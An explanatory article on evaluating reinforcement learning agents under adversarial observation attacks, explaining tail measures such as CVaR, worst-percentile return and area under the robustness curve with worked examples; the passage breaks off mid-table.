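# Measuring the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Agents: Conditional Value at Risk, Worst-Percentile Return and Area Under the Robustness Curve

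## What does average return leave out when an agent is attacked?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot. An agent's robustness is its ability to keep performing when something disturbs it. One much-studied disturbance is tampering with the agent's observations, such as its camera image, GPS position or joint sensor readings. Researchers usually measure performance as an average score over many attempts, but under attack an average can hide severe failures. Some therefore also report tail measures, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which describe the worst outcomes, and the area under the robustness curve (AUC), which summarises performance across attack strengths.

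### Policies, episodes and returns

At each time step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state and chooses an action. The action moves the environment to its next state and earns the agent a numerical reward. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a given observation s. In most current work, the policy is a neural network.

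An episode is one complete attempt at the task, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted return, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1 (Behzadan and Munir, 2018, *The Faults in Our π\*s*). Evaluations mostly report the undiscounted total.

Many of the experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator with a set of simple robots. One robot, Hopper, has a single leg and earns reward for moving forward. The agent observes 11 numbers, such as joint angles and velocities. A competent agent collects a return a little above 3,000.

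Each training run starts from a network with random weights and adjusts them as experience comes in, so two runs of the same algorithm with the same settings produce different agents, sometimes very different ones. Measuring how robust one agent is therefore differs from measuring how robust the algorithm's agents are in general. Because of this variation, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained at least 15 agents per setting in one experiment in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* and plotted the spread.

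### What an observation attack does

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS readings. An error in the reading does not move the car. But the car steers by the reading, and an unsafe policy can drive it into a wall. An observation attack produces such errors on purpose, after training has finished and the policy no longer changes:

1. The environment is in a true state s.
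2. The attacker replaces the agent's observation of s with a perturbed observation ŝ, which must lie close to s.
3. The policy chooses its action from π(a|ŝ) instead of π(a|s).
4. The environment applies that action to the true state s, pays out the reward and moves to a new true state.
5. The attacker perturbs the observation of the new state, and so on until the episode ends.

"Close" usually means inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the set of all ŝ with ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε. The ℓ∞ norm of a list of numbers is the largest absolute value in it, so the attacker may change every number in the observation at once, each by at most ε, the attack budget. Suppose one of Hopper's sensor readings, rescaled to a standard range, is 0.40. With ε = 0.075, the attacker may report anything from 0.325 to 0.475, and may change each of the other ten readings by up to the same amount. For Atari games, Zhang and colleagues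 scaled pixel values to lie between 0 and 1 and allowed a change of 1/255, which is one brightness level. Attacks of this size lowered an ordinary Pong agent's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, distinguishes between disruptions to the agent's observations, disruptions to its actions before they reach the environment, and changes to the environment itself, such as a heavier robot or a stronger wind. The measures discussed here would work for any of these, but most of the evidence comes from observation attacks.

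An agent's mistake affects what happens next, whereas an image classifier's wrong label has no effect on the next picture. A wrong action at step 10 puts the environment in a worse true state at step 11, where the attacker perturbs the observation again. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrow bridge to illustrate how much the timing matters. On open ground, where many nearby states lead to similar futures, an agent can lose nearly all its information and still recover. On the bridge, full corruption of the observation makes crossing virtually impossible. The same attack budget can therefore barely change the return in one episode and wipe it out in another. Returns under attack can then fall into two clusters with little in between, a distribution that an average describes badly.

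The brittleness of neural networks only partly explains why agents fail under attack, because an agent without a network can fail too. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a small grid world whose agent uses an exact lookup table instead of a network. The agent walks to its target when there is no attack, but repeatedly walks into a trap when an attacker can shift its observed position by one cell.

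Clean return, the return without any attack, is a poor guide to the return under attack. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the same 2021 paper compares PPO, a standard algorithm, with SA-PPO, a variant that discourages the policy from changing its action when the observation changes slightly. The PPO agent had the higher clean return, 7,117 against 3,632, but under the strongest attack its return fell to −660, while the SA-PPO agent's was still 3,028.

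### The attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the policy's loss, a measure of how far the network is from its preferred output, changes with each number in the observation. It then moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss: ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇L). Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and staying inside the ε-ball around the original observation. The open-source evaluation library RoAd-RL (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) uses ten steps of size ε/10 by default.

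Both methods target only the current decision. They push the agent away from the action it would have taken, whether or not that action mattered. Learned attackers account for the rest of the episode, but they must be trained first.

Robust SARSA (Zhang et al., 2020) first learns a value function Q(s, a) from the agent's behavior. This function estimates the return that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. A penalty keeps the estimate from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, because sharp changes give the attack a bad search direction. The attack then uses gradients to find an observation, close to the true one, that makes the agent take a low-value action.

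SA-RL, from the 2021 paper, trains the attacker by reinforcement learning. The attacker's action is the perturbation, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The method relies on the lemma that, once the agent's policy is fixed, the agent and environment together form an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for the attacker, and the best solution to that problem is the strongest possible attack. In practice the attacker is a neural network that finds only an approximate solution, which is why Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks. The approximate attack was still stronger than Robust SARSA on Ant, a four-legged robot. Robust SARSA cut a PPO agent's return from 5,687 to 268, which amounts to making the robot stand still, while SA-RL cut it to −872 by making the robot walk the wrong way.

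*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced PA-AD, in which a learned attacker decides which action would hurt the agent most and a gradient step finds an observation that leads the agent to take it. This makes the search easier when observations are long lists of numbers (Ant's has 111), but PA-AD needs access to the agent's network, whereas SA-RL only needs to run the agent. The paper reports that PA-AD beats SA-RL in most MuJoCo tests.

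No single attack method is the strongest against every agent. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested six kinds of robustly trained agent on HalfCheetah, and each of the three learned attacks was the strongest against at least one of them. An attack's settings, such as its learning rate, also affect its strength, so they count each combination of attack method and settings as a separate attacker.

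### One evaluation, four axes

A full evaluation therefore produces a table of returns R(i, j, k, ε), where i is the episode, j is the attacker, k is the training run that produced the agent, and ε is the budget. An overall average doesn't show which episodes, attackers, runs or budgets produced the low returns.

An invented example shows the damage on one axis. Two agents each have a clean return of 3,000. Each agent faces the same five attackers, all with the same budget, and every entry is a mean return over 50 episodes.

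| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Attacker 4 | Attacker 5 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 2,200 | 2,100 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Agent B | 2,500 | 2,450 | 2,550 | 2,400 | 100 | 2,000 |

The two agents have the same mean return. The median is more misleading because it is higher for agent B (2,450 against 2,000), even though attacker 5 defeats agent B almost completely. The mean would be a fair summary if all five attackers were equally likely, but an adversary who can try all five will use the fifth against agent B every time.

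Agent A may also be less steady than it looks. Its 1,800 against attacker 5 could come from 50 episodes of about 1,800 each, or from 30 episodes at 3,000 and 20 at zero, in which case it fails outright in two out of five episodes. The two cases look the same in the table because its returns are averaged over episodes.

Both effects occur in real data. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues attacked one SA-PPO agent with Robust SARSA and with SA-RL, for 50 episodes each. The mean returns were close, at 1,130 and 1,076, but the standard deviations were 42 and 791. Nearly every episode under Robust SARSA went about equally badly, while returns under SA-RL varied widely. Andam and colleagues compared results across attackers by running five agents against 432 configurations of PA-AD. An agent that failed catastrophically against some of these attackers ranked first by both mean and median return, ahead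 of an agent with no catastrophic failures.

### How researchers have reported robustness

Early studies were small. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) applied FGSM to agents playing four Atari games and reported the average return over ten episodes at several perturbation budgets. In many cases ε = 0.001 cut performance by half or more, although a change that small is lost when the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format. A year later Behzadan and Munir reviewed the field and called its metrics "generally ad hoc and non-generalizable". All the studies measured mean return under attack. Many also reported the smallest perturbation that made an attack succeed, or the number of steps an attacker needed to reach its goal. When the attacker had no access to the agent's network, researchers often measured the share of perturbations made for one model that also worked on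 another.

The size of the smallest successful perturbation does not depend on a budget chosen in advance. But it requires a definition of success, and it does not measure how much return the agent loses once the perturbation reaches that size. Two agents may both start to fail at ε = 0.02, with one losing a tenth of its return there and the other losing all of it.

Mean return at one fixed attack budget became the main result usually reported for robust agents on the MuJoCo tasks. Zhang and colleagues used budgets of 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for Ant and HalfCheetah. Five years later, Andam and colleagues used the same values in their main results for the three of these robots they tested, citing common practice. Shared budgets make papers easier to compare, but a ranking of agents at 0.075 may not hold at 0.05 or 0.1.

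Even then, few papers take a plain average over everything. They summarise each axis in a different way, and it is easy to miss which way:

| Axis | Zhang and colleagues (2021) | Andam and colleagues | Mohan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Episodes | mean of 50 | interquartile mean of 1,000 | 120 per budget |
| Attackers | lowest result among hundreds | minimum and CVaR over 2,328 learned attackers | FGSM, PGD and a third gradient attack, each separately |
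| Training runs | median agent of 21 | 3 runs | 1 agent per algorithm and task |
| Budgets | one per task | one per task in the main results | five, from 0 to 0.05, combined into an AUC |

The 2021 figures are thus worst cases across attackers but averages across episodes, for an agent of middling robustness among 21 trained the same way. Half of those agents did no better, and the headline table does not show how much worse the weakest were. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reports an average across attacks beside the result for each attack, and that average can lead readers to make the mistake illustrated by the invented table. The interquartile mean in the third column drops the lowest and highest quarters before averaging, which reduces the effect of flukes but also removes the worst episodes.

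Tail measures replace the average over episodes or attackers with a measure of the worst results: the minimum, the worst-percentile return (the value at which the worst few per cent begin) or CVaR (the average within those worst few per cent). The AUC replaces the single budget with a range, by adding up performance along the curve of return against ε. Mohan and colleagues include both kinds of measure in their library, although the benchmark results they report are AUCs. Neither kind can replace the other, because a CVaR at ε = 0.075 gives no information about ε = 0.1, and an AUC built from mean returns still averages over episodes or attackers at every point on its curve.

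## How are the minimum, the worst-percentile return and CVaR defined, and how do they differ?

All three tail measures can be computed from a list of returns sorted from worst to best. The minimum return is the first entry. The worst-percentile return is the entry a fraction α of the way through the list, and CVaR is the average of the returns up to that entry. The calculation is the same whether the returns come from episodes, attackers or training runs.

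Suppose agent A collects 100 in nineteen of twenty episodes and −500 in the remaining one, while agent B collects 68 every time.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 70 | 68 | A |
| 10th-percentile return | 100 | 68 | A |
| CVaR at α = 0.10 | −200 | 68 | B |
| Minimum | −500 | 68 | B |

A tenth of agent A's twenty results is two, so its 10th-percentile return is the second-worst result, 100. Its CVaR is the average of the two worst results, −500 and 100, which is −200.

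The percentile marks where the tail begins but doesn't measure how far it extends. If agent A's bad episode ended at −5,000 instead of −500, its 10th-percentile return would still be 100, while its CVaR would fall to −2,450 and its mean to −155. VaR and CVaR come from finance, and Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain the difference in terms of an investor's losses. VaR is the smallest loss among the worst cases, and CVaR is the expected loss among them. For an agent, the 10th-percentile return is therefore the best result within the worst tenth of episodes, which makes it an odd measure of how bad those episodes are.

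Agents with different worst returns can also have the same CVaR. Suppose agent C collects −200 in two episodes and 100 in the other eighteen. Its mean of 70 and its CVaR at 0.10 of −200 are the same as agent A's, but its minimum is −200 rather than −500. If −500 means a wrecked robot and −200 does not, agent C is safer, but only the minimum ranks it higher. The 10th-percentile return ranks agent A higher, at 100 compared with −200 for agent C. However, the minimum does not depend on how often the worst result occurs. An agent that collected −500 in every second episode would have the same minimum as agent A.

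### The exact definitions

Let Z be the return of a randomly chosen episode. The worst-percentile return at level α is

VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α,

and CVaR is the average of these percentile returns over all levels from 0 to α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(Z) du.

Agent A's percentile return is −500 at every level up to 0.05 and 100 at every level above it, so its average over levels 0 to 0.10 is again −200. Because the percentile return never falls as the level rises, CVaR is never higher than the percentile return at the same α. An agent with a good CVaR therefore also has a good percentile return, but agent A shows that an agent with a good percentile return can have a poor CVaR.

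VaR can be defined with a lower quantile, which uses "≥ α" as above, or an upper quantile, which uses "> α" (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002, *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*). The two usually agree, but agent A's 5th-percentile return is −500 by the lower quantile and 100 by the upper one. The Python library NumPy interpolates between neighbouring entries by default and gives 70. All three values are defensible, whereas CVaR at 0.05 is −500 with either quantile.

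### CVaR as a maximum

Many papers on reinforcement learning define CVaR by a formula that looks nothing like an average. For returns, it is

CVaR_α(Z) = max over w of { w − E[(w − Z)⁺]/α },

where (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The number w is a trial threshold. E[(w − Z)⁺] is the average shortfall below that threshold, with every episode that reaches the threshold counting as zero. These are some values for agent A at α = 0.10:

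| Threshold w | Average shortfall below w | w − shortfall/0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −500 | 0 | −500 |
| 0 | 25 | −250 |
| 100 | 30 | −200 |
| 200 | 130 | −1,100 |

The maximum is −200, at w = 100. Raising w by one point increases the first term by 1 and the shortfall by the share of episodes below w, which the formula divides by α. The formula's value therefore increases with w as long as fewer than a fraction α of the episodes lie below w, and stops increasing at the α-quantile. There, the formula subtracts the tail's average depth below the quantile from the quantile itself, so the maximum equals the tail average.

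Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, derived the formula for losses, so their version is a minimum rather than a maximum. They used it to choose investments with a low CVaR without computing VaR first. They assumed that losses vary continuously. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, dropped that assumption, which matters here because the cumulative distribution of any finite list of returns rises in jumps.

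Someone scoring a finished agent can sort the returns and skip the maximisation, but the formula explains why the choice of quantile doesn't affect CVaR. At α = 0.05, every threshold from −500 to 100 gives agent A the same value, −500. Those endpoints are the lower and upper quantiles, and Acerbi and Tasche prove that the optimal thresholds always form the interval from one to the other.

### Fractions of an episode, and ties

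With a finite sample, αn is often not a whole number. Fifty episodes, the number behind many of the MuJoCo results of Zhang and colleagues, contain two and a half episodes in their worst 5%. The solution is to count the last episode in part. Write the sorted returns as z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ … ≤ zₙ and let k be the whole part of αn. Then

CVaR estimate = [z₁ + … + z_k + (αn − k) · z_(k+1)] / (αn),

where the fractional term disappears if αn is whole. For fifty episodes at α = 0.05, add the two worst returns and half of the third, then divide by 2.5. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, work through a similar case with six equally likely scenarios and a tail of 5/12. The two worst scenarios get a weight of 2/5 each and the third-worst gets 1/5.

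The fraction can matter a lot in small samples. Agent A's CVaR at α = 0.075 covers one and a half episodes and comes to −300. Dropping the half episode gives −500, and rounding up to two episodes gives −200. Acerbi and Tasche's estimator drops the fraction, and their 2002 paper proves that it still converges to the true CVaR as the sample grows, so either version works with thousands of episodes. With fewer than 1/α returns, dropping the fraction leaves nothing to average, while the fractional version equals the minimum, as it does for a CVaR at 0.10 over five attackers.

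Ties cause a different error. Many authors define CVaR as a conditional average, E[Z | Z ≤ VaR_α(Z)]. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition in a set of metrics that describe how much an algorithm's performance varies. The definition is correct if returns vary continuously, but it fails for agent A. The 10th-percentile return is 100 and all twenty returns are at or below 100, so the conditional average is 70, the plain mean. Agent A then beats agent B again, because the measure no longer describes only the tail. Averaging only the returns strictly below the percentile gives −500, which is too low.

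Acerbi and Tasche correct for this by subtracting the surplus. Writing v for VaR_α(Z), their definition is

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) · { E[Z · 1(Z ≤ v)] − v · (P(Z ≤ v) − α) },

where 1(Z ≤ v) equals 1 when the return is at or below v and 0 otherwise. For agent A, the first term inside the braces is 70. All of the probability lies at or below 100, which is 0.90 more than the tail should contain, so the second term is 100 × 0.90 = 90. Dividing the difference of −20 by 0.10 gives −200. The sorted-list estimator needs no such correction, because it counts entries by position rather than by value.

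Ties are common in reinforcement learning. In Pong, every complete defeat scores −21, and a task that scores 1 for success and 0 for failure has only two possible returns. If an agent fails in 3% of episodes on such a task, its 5th-percentile return is 1, its conditional average is 0.97 and its CVaR at 0.05 is 0.4. CVaR here equals 1 − f/α for any failure rate f up to α, so it adds no information to the failure rate, which is easier to understand.

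### From the minimum to the mean

Changing α moves CVaR between two familiar numbers. At α = 1 the tail is the whole list and CVaR is the mean. As α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the minimum, and for n equally weighted returns it equals the minimum as soon as α is 1/n or less. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, note the same limits for costs, where the worst case is the maximum. (They are interested in CVaR because it also equals an expected cost under worst-case changes to the environment.)

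| α | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A, CVaR | −500 | −200 | −20 | 40 | 70 |
| Agent A, percentile return | −500 or 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent B, either measure | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |

From α = 0.05 upwards, agent A's CVaR is 100 − 30/α, which reaches agent B's value of 68 at α = 0.9375. Agent B therefore has the better CVaR at every level below about 0.94, so the result in the first table does not depend on choosing α = 0.10. This range is so wide partly because the two agents' means are close. If agent B always collected 30, the order would flip at α ≈ 0.43, and the choice of level would need more justification.

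Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR never falls as α rises and that it changes continuously. The percentile return can jump. Between α = 0.049 and α = 0.051, agent A's percentile return goes from −500 to 100, while its CVaR goes from −500 to −488. There is no principled reason to prefer 0.051 to 0.049, so a score that depends this heavily on the choice is hard to trust.

### Coherence, and how much of it matters for agents

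In finance, the argument between VaR and CVaR has largely been about coherence. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Restated for a score V, where higher is better, they are:

- Monotonicity: if one agent does at least as well as another in every possible outcome, its score is at least as high.
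- Translation invariance: adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to the score.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every return by a positive constant multiplies the score by that constant.
- Subadditivity: the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the separate risks. For scores the sign flips, so V(X + Y) ≥ V(X) + V(Y).

VaR has every property except subadditivity. In Acerbi and Tasche's counterexample, with numbers filled in here, two bonds each lose 100 with probability 4% and otherwise lose nothing, and they never fail together. Each bond fails less than 5% of the time, so its 5th-percentile outcome is 0. An investor who holds both loses 100 with probability 8%, so the 5th-percentile outcome is −100, even though each bond looks riskless by this measure. CVaR at 0.05 is −80 for each bond and −100 for the pair, which is better than the sum of −160, as it should be, because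 the two losses never coincide. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, 2001) gives another case, in which two positions have a 5% VaR of 8.9 each and a combined VaR of 27.8.

Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call VaR a measure of risk because of this failure, and they compare using it to measuring temperature with a barometer. The failure matters for a bank, which may set aside capital for each branch separately and needs the total to cover the whole bank. It matters much less for scoring agents, because an evaluator compares two agents' returns and hardly ever adds them together.

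CVaR's subadditivity can help when an evaluator tests a delivery robot separately on two legs of a route. Adding the two CVaRs gives a lower bound on the CVaR of the whole trip, provided the robot behaves on each leg as it would during the trip. Adding two percentile returns gives no such bound. Subadditivity also helps in optimisation because, together with positive homogeneity, it implies convexity, so any local optimum a portfolio optimiser finds is also a global one. Training a neural network is not a convex problem under any of these measures, so little of that benefit carries over.

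Monotonicity matters far more, and some popular scores lack it, such as the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose agent D collects 68 in half of its episodes and 200 in the other half. It is never worse than agent B, but its mean is 134 and its standard deviation is 66, so its mean minus two standard deviations is 2, against 68 for agent B. Agent D scores lower because its good episodes raise its standard deviation. Sarykalin and colleagues reject this type of measure for this reason, and Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, makes the same objection to penalising the mean by the variance. The minimum, the percentile return and CVaR are all monotonic.

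All three tail measures are translation invariant and positively homogeneous, so their rankings of agents do not depend on the units of reward. Doubling every reward or adding ten points per episode leaves the order unchanged, as long as every agent gets the same adjustment. Chan and colleagues divide their metrics for finished policies by each algorithm's median performance, which can change the order. An agent with a CVaR of 60 and a median of 100 then scores 0.60 and ranks below an agent with a CVaR of 50 and a median of 60, which scores 0.83. This is a reasonable way to measure consistency, but it no longer measures how much return an agent earns in its bad episodes.

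A better argument for CVaR than coherence is that it responds to both the frequency and the depth of the worst results. The mean and the minimum are also coherent, and the need for other measures arose because the mean can hide rare failures.

How much the choice of measure matters depends on the shape of the return distribution. If returns are normally distributed, the 5th-percentile return lies about 1.64 standard deviations below the mean and CVaR about 2.06, so both measures rank agents with equal means in the same order. VaR is also subadditive in that case. With skewed or clustered returns, which attacks can produce, the two measures can rank agents differently and VaR can fail to be subadditive.

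### The case for percentiles

VaR's insensitivity to the depth of the tail is sometimes an advantage. Sarykalin and colleagues point out that VaR leaves out the part of the distribution that is often poorly estimated, and that its estimates are statistically more stable than those of CVaR. Suppose an agent collects about 3,000 in each of 99 episodes, and a fault in the physics simulator produces a return of −50,000 in the hundredth. The 10th-percentile return stays near 3,000. CVaR at 0.10 averages that episode with nine ordinary ones and drops to −2,300, which reflects the simulator fault more than the agent's performance.

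The same authors give the counterargument that VaR may not register rare, enormous losses. For example, a trader who sells options without holding the underlying asset usually earns a small fee but occasionally owes an enormous sum. An attack that rarely succeeds but then ruins the episode produces similar returns. In a robustness test, extreme returns are often what the evaluator is looking for, so it seems better to inspect those episodes and remove genuine faults than to pick a measure that cannot detect extreme returns.

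Percentiles are also easier to state as a guarantee. "In 95% of episodes, the agent collects at least 100" is true of agent A and needs no explanation. The corresponding CVaR of −500 does need explaining, and the CVaR of −200 at α = 0.10 is not a return that agent A ever collects. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) uses such a guarantee as its objective, seeking the policy with the highest value y such that the return is at least y with probability 1 − δ. Setting δ = 0 gives the worst case and δ = 0.5 gives the median, while the paper describes a small value such as 0.05 as common practice. The probability is over models of the environment that fit the available data, not over episodes, so a 95% guarantee of this type does not mean that the return will be at least y in 95 episodes out of 100.

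If a task has a natural pass mark, a percentile may be all an evaluator needs. Requiring the 5th-percentile return to reach the mark means that at most about 5% of episodes can fall below it. When every failure is equally bad, as with a drone that either lands or crashes, differences between the failing returns reflect only arbitrary choices in the reward function, so averaging those returns, as CVaR does, adds only noise.

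### Signs, levels and names

Finance papers mostly measure losses, where the bad tail is on the right. Papers on planning often use costs, and papers on deep reinforcement learning use returns. Some authors name the tail by its size (0.10) and others by what lies outside it (0.90). Agent A's CVaR over its worst 10% of episodes would therefore appear in different guises:

| Work | Quantity | Level for the worst 10% | Agent A's CVaR |
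| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | loss | 0.90 | 200 |
| Sarykalin and colleagues | loss | 0.90 | 200 |
| Acerbi and Tasche | profit, with the sign reversed at the end | 0.10 | 200 |
| Chow and colleagues | cost | 0.10 | 200 |
| Chan and colleagues | performance | 0.10 | −200, with ties treated correctly |

A mix-up over the level is easy to miss because the output looks plausible. Someone who enters 0.90 into code that expects the size of the tail gets the average of agent A's worst 90% of episodes, which is about 67. Agent B still scores higher, at 68, but the margin shrinks from 268 points to about one, and the catastrophic episode is barely visible in the result.

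Even specialists mix up the conventions. Chow and colleagues describe VaR as the 1 − α quantile but give the formula for the α quantile in the same sentence. Sarykalin and colleagues use levels near 1 throughout, except in one formula copied from work with the opposite convention, where the integral covers the wrong end of the distribution. Running CVaR code on a list whose CVaR is known, such as agent A's, is a quick way to check it.

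The CVaR discussed so far is what Rigter calls static CVaR, which is applied once, to the total return of an episode. Dynamic CVaR applies the measure again at every step. Rigter's example is a two-step process with four equally likely endings, the worst two of which have total costs of 4 and 2. Static CVaR at α = 0.5 is the average of these two costs, 3. Dynamic CVaR at the same α considers only the worse half of the transitions at each step, which gives 4. The dynamic version suits some planning algorithms, but its pessimism accumulates over the steps, and its value is no longer the average over the worst fraction α of episodes.

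CVaR is also called expected shortfall, mean shortfall and tail VaR. Tail VaR is an average, even though its name contains VaR, the name of the threshold. Tail conditional expectation is the uncorrected conditional average, which differs from CVaR when there are ties. "The return in the worst 10% of episodes" can mean either the threshold or the average. For agent A, the threshold is 100 and the average is −200.

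## Worst cases of what, and does the choice change which agent ranks first?

Anyone can compute CVaR from any list of numbers, so "the worst 5%" means nothing until someone says what is on the list. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, there are four obvious candidates:

| Population | The worst 5% are | What produces the bad cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Episodes of one policy | the agent's unluckiest episodes | chance |
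| Attacker configurations | the attackers that hurt the agent most | an opponent's choice |
| Training runs | the weakest agents that an algorithm turns out | chance, before anyone uses the agent |
| Plausible environments | the versions of the world in which the policy earns least | missing data |

The last column affects how to interpret the number. A developer can discard a badly trained agent before deployment but can't do the same with an unlucky episode. An opponent who has found a strong attacker will use it every time, even if such attackers are rare. Collecting more data reduces uncertainty about the environment but doesn't help in the other three cases.

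### Training runs and rollouts

In 2019, Chan and colleagues proposed applying CVaR along three axes. The first is time within a single training run. Suppose an agent scores 100, 90, 95 and 70 at four successive checks during training. Its largest drop between two checks is 25, and its largest drop from the best score so far is 30. Chan and colleagues apply CVaR to both kinds of drop, because the first picks up sudden collapses and the second also picks up slow declines. The second axis is the training run, where CVaR is the average of the worst final performances across many runs of the same algorithm. The third is the rollout, a stretch of running the finished policy, such as one episode.

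"Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" tested five algorithms on seven simulated-robot tasks, with 30 training runs per task and 30 rollouts of each finished policy. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance and were about equal. SAC beat TD3 on every reliability metric taken during training, but both did relatively poorly on the metrics for finished policies. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability metrics.

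The metrics for finished policies are relative to each algorithm's median, and SAC and TD3 have high medians. The rankings therefore show that these two were not the most consistent, but they do not show which algorithm earns the most in its worst rollouts.

A tail over training runs also depends on what is allowed to vary between runs. Researchers usually tune an algorithm's hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), fix the best ones, and then repeat training with different random seeds. The tail then reflects only bad luck with seeds. In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) describe an extreme case in which an algorithm treats every parameter of the policy as a hyperparameter. Tuning finds the optimal policy, every later "training run" reproduces it, and the tail over runs looks perfect. They propose drawing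 the hyperparameters at random for each run instead. The worst 5% of those runs would include bad settings as well as bad seeds, which is closer to what someone faces when applying the algorithm to a new problem without time to tune it.

### Plausible environments

In some applications, such as medicine, an agent has to learn from a fixed set of old records. Many different models of the environment's transition probabilities fit those records, and the percentile criterion of Behzadian and colleagues takes its percentile over those models. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is the same as maximising value at risk over the models. They don't compare their results with the many methods that apply CVaR to randomness within the environment, because those methods have a different objective.

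An example that both papers use shows how different it is. An agent makes one move and lands in one of three places, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The data suggest that the bad outcome has a probability of about 4.8%, but that figure is uncertain. (Formally, the three probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1.) The average return is 0.19. At α = 0.20, the tail measures work out as follows:

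| Population | Percentile return | CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Episodes | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Plausible models | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Fewer than one episode in twenty ends badly, so the 20th-percentile episode is a good one. The worst fifth of episodes contains all of the bad ones, and they bring its average below zero. The figures for models are milder because each model contributes its expected return, which averages over good and bad episodes. In four-fifths of the plausible models, the chance of the bad outcome is below 7.7%. At 7.7% the expected return is 0.15, though Lobo and colleagues give 0.17. With ten times as many records in the same proportions, both model figures would rise towards 0.19, while the episode figures would hardly change.

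### Reward functions for a network defender

The choice of a tail measure over an average changed the winner in a study of agents that defend computer networks. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained agents with different reward functions and scored them all by the number of compromised machines per time step. In this study the attacker breaks into the simulated network and does not tamper with what the agent observes. Lower scores are better, so the bad tail is at the top. They ran 25 training runs per reward function and tested the final policies for 1,000 episodes. On MiniCAGE, a simulated company network with 13 machines, they found:

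| Reward function | Mean, PPO | Worst 5%, PPO | Mean, DQN | Worst 5%, DQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 1.48 | 2.97 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 1.35 | 2.93 | 1.51 | 2.85 |
| Simulator's default | 1.41 | 2.02 | 1.57 | 2.32 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 2.75 | 3.65 |

With both training algorithms, PPO and DQN, switching from the mean to the worst 5% reverses the order of the top three agents. The sparse positive reward, which is given only while the intruder is confined to the least important machines, produces the best mean and the third-best tail. The default reward, a long list of penalties, produces the best tail. Bates and colleagues attribute this to attacks on the network's most important server, which intruders hit an average of 0.28 times per episode under the sparse positive reward and 0.03 times under the default. They conclude that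 sparse rewards generally produce lower-risk agents, which holds in their other, simpler simulator but is contradicted by the tail results here.

It is harder to tell which population the tail covers. The text describes rollouts of each trained policy, the formula takes a set of mean episodic returns, and an appendix refers to the "worst 5% of policies". With 25 policies and 1,000 episodes each, the worst 5% is either 1,250 episodes or 1.25 policies. A network operator would want to know which, because if a few bad training runs cause the tail, testing several agents and keeping a good one solves the problem, but if every agent has occasional terrible episodes, selection won't help. Results from the simpler simulator suggest that the two populations were mixed up or that the figures come from different data, since the average of the worst 5% is 4.99 and the mean is 5.11, and the worst 5%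 cannot do better than the average of the same population.

### The order of averaging matters

Most evaluations have more than one axis, and the result depends on which one the evaluator collapses first. Suppose agent E meets two attackers for ten episodes each. Against attacker 1 it collects 100 every time. Against attacker 2 it collects 100 in eight episodes and 0 in the other two. Agent F collects 70 in every episode against either attacker. With α = 0.10:

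| Calculation | Agent E | Agent F | Better agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of all returns | 90 | 70 | E |
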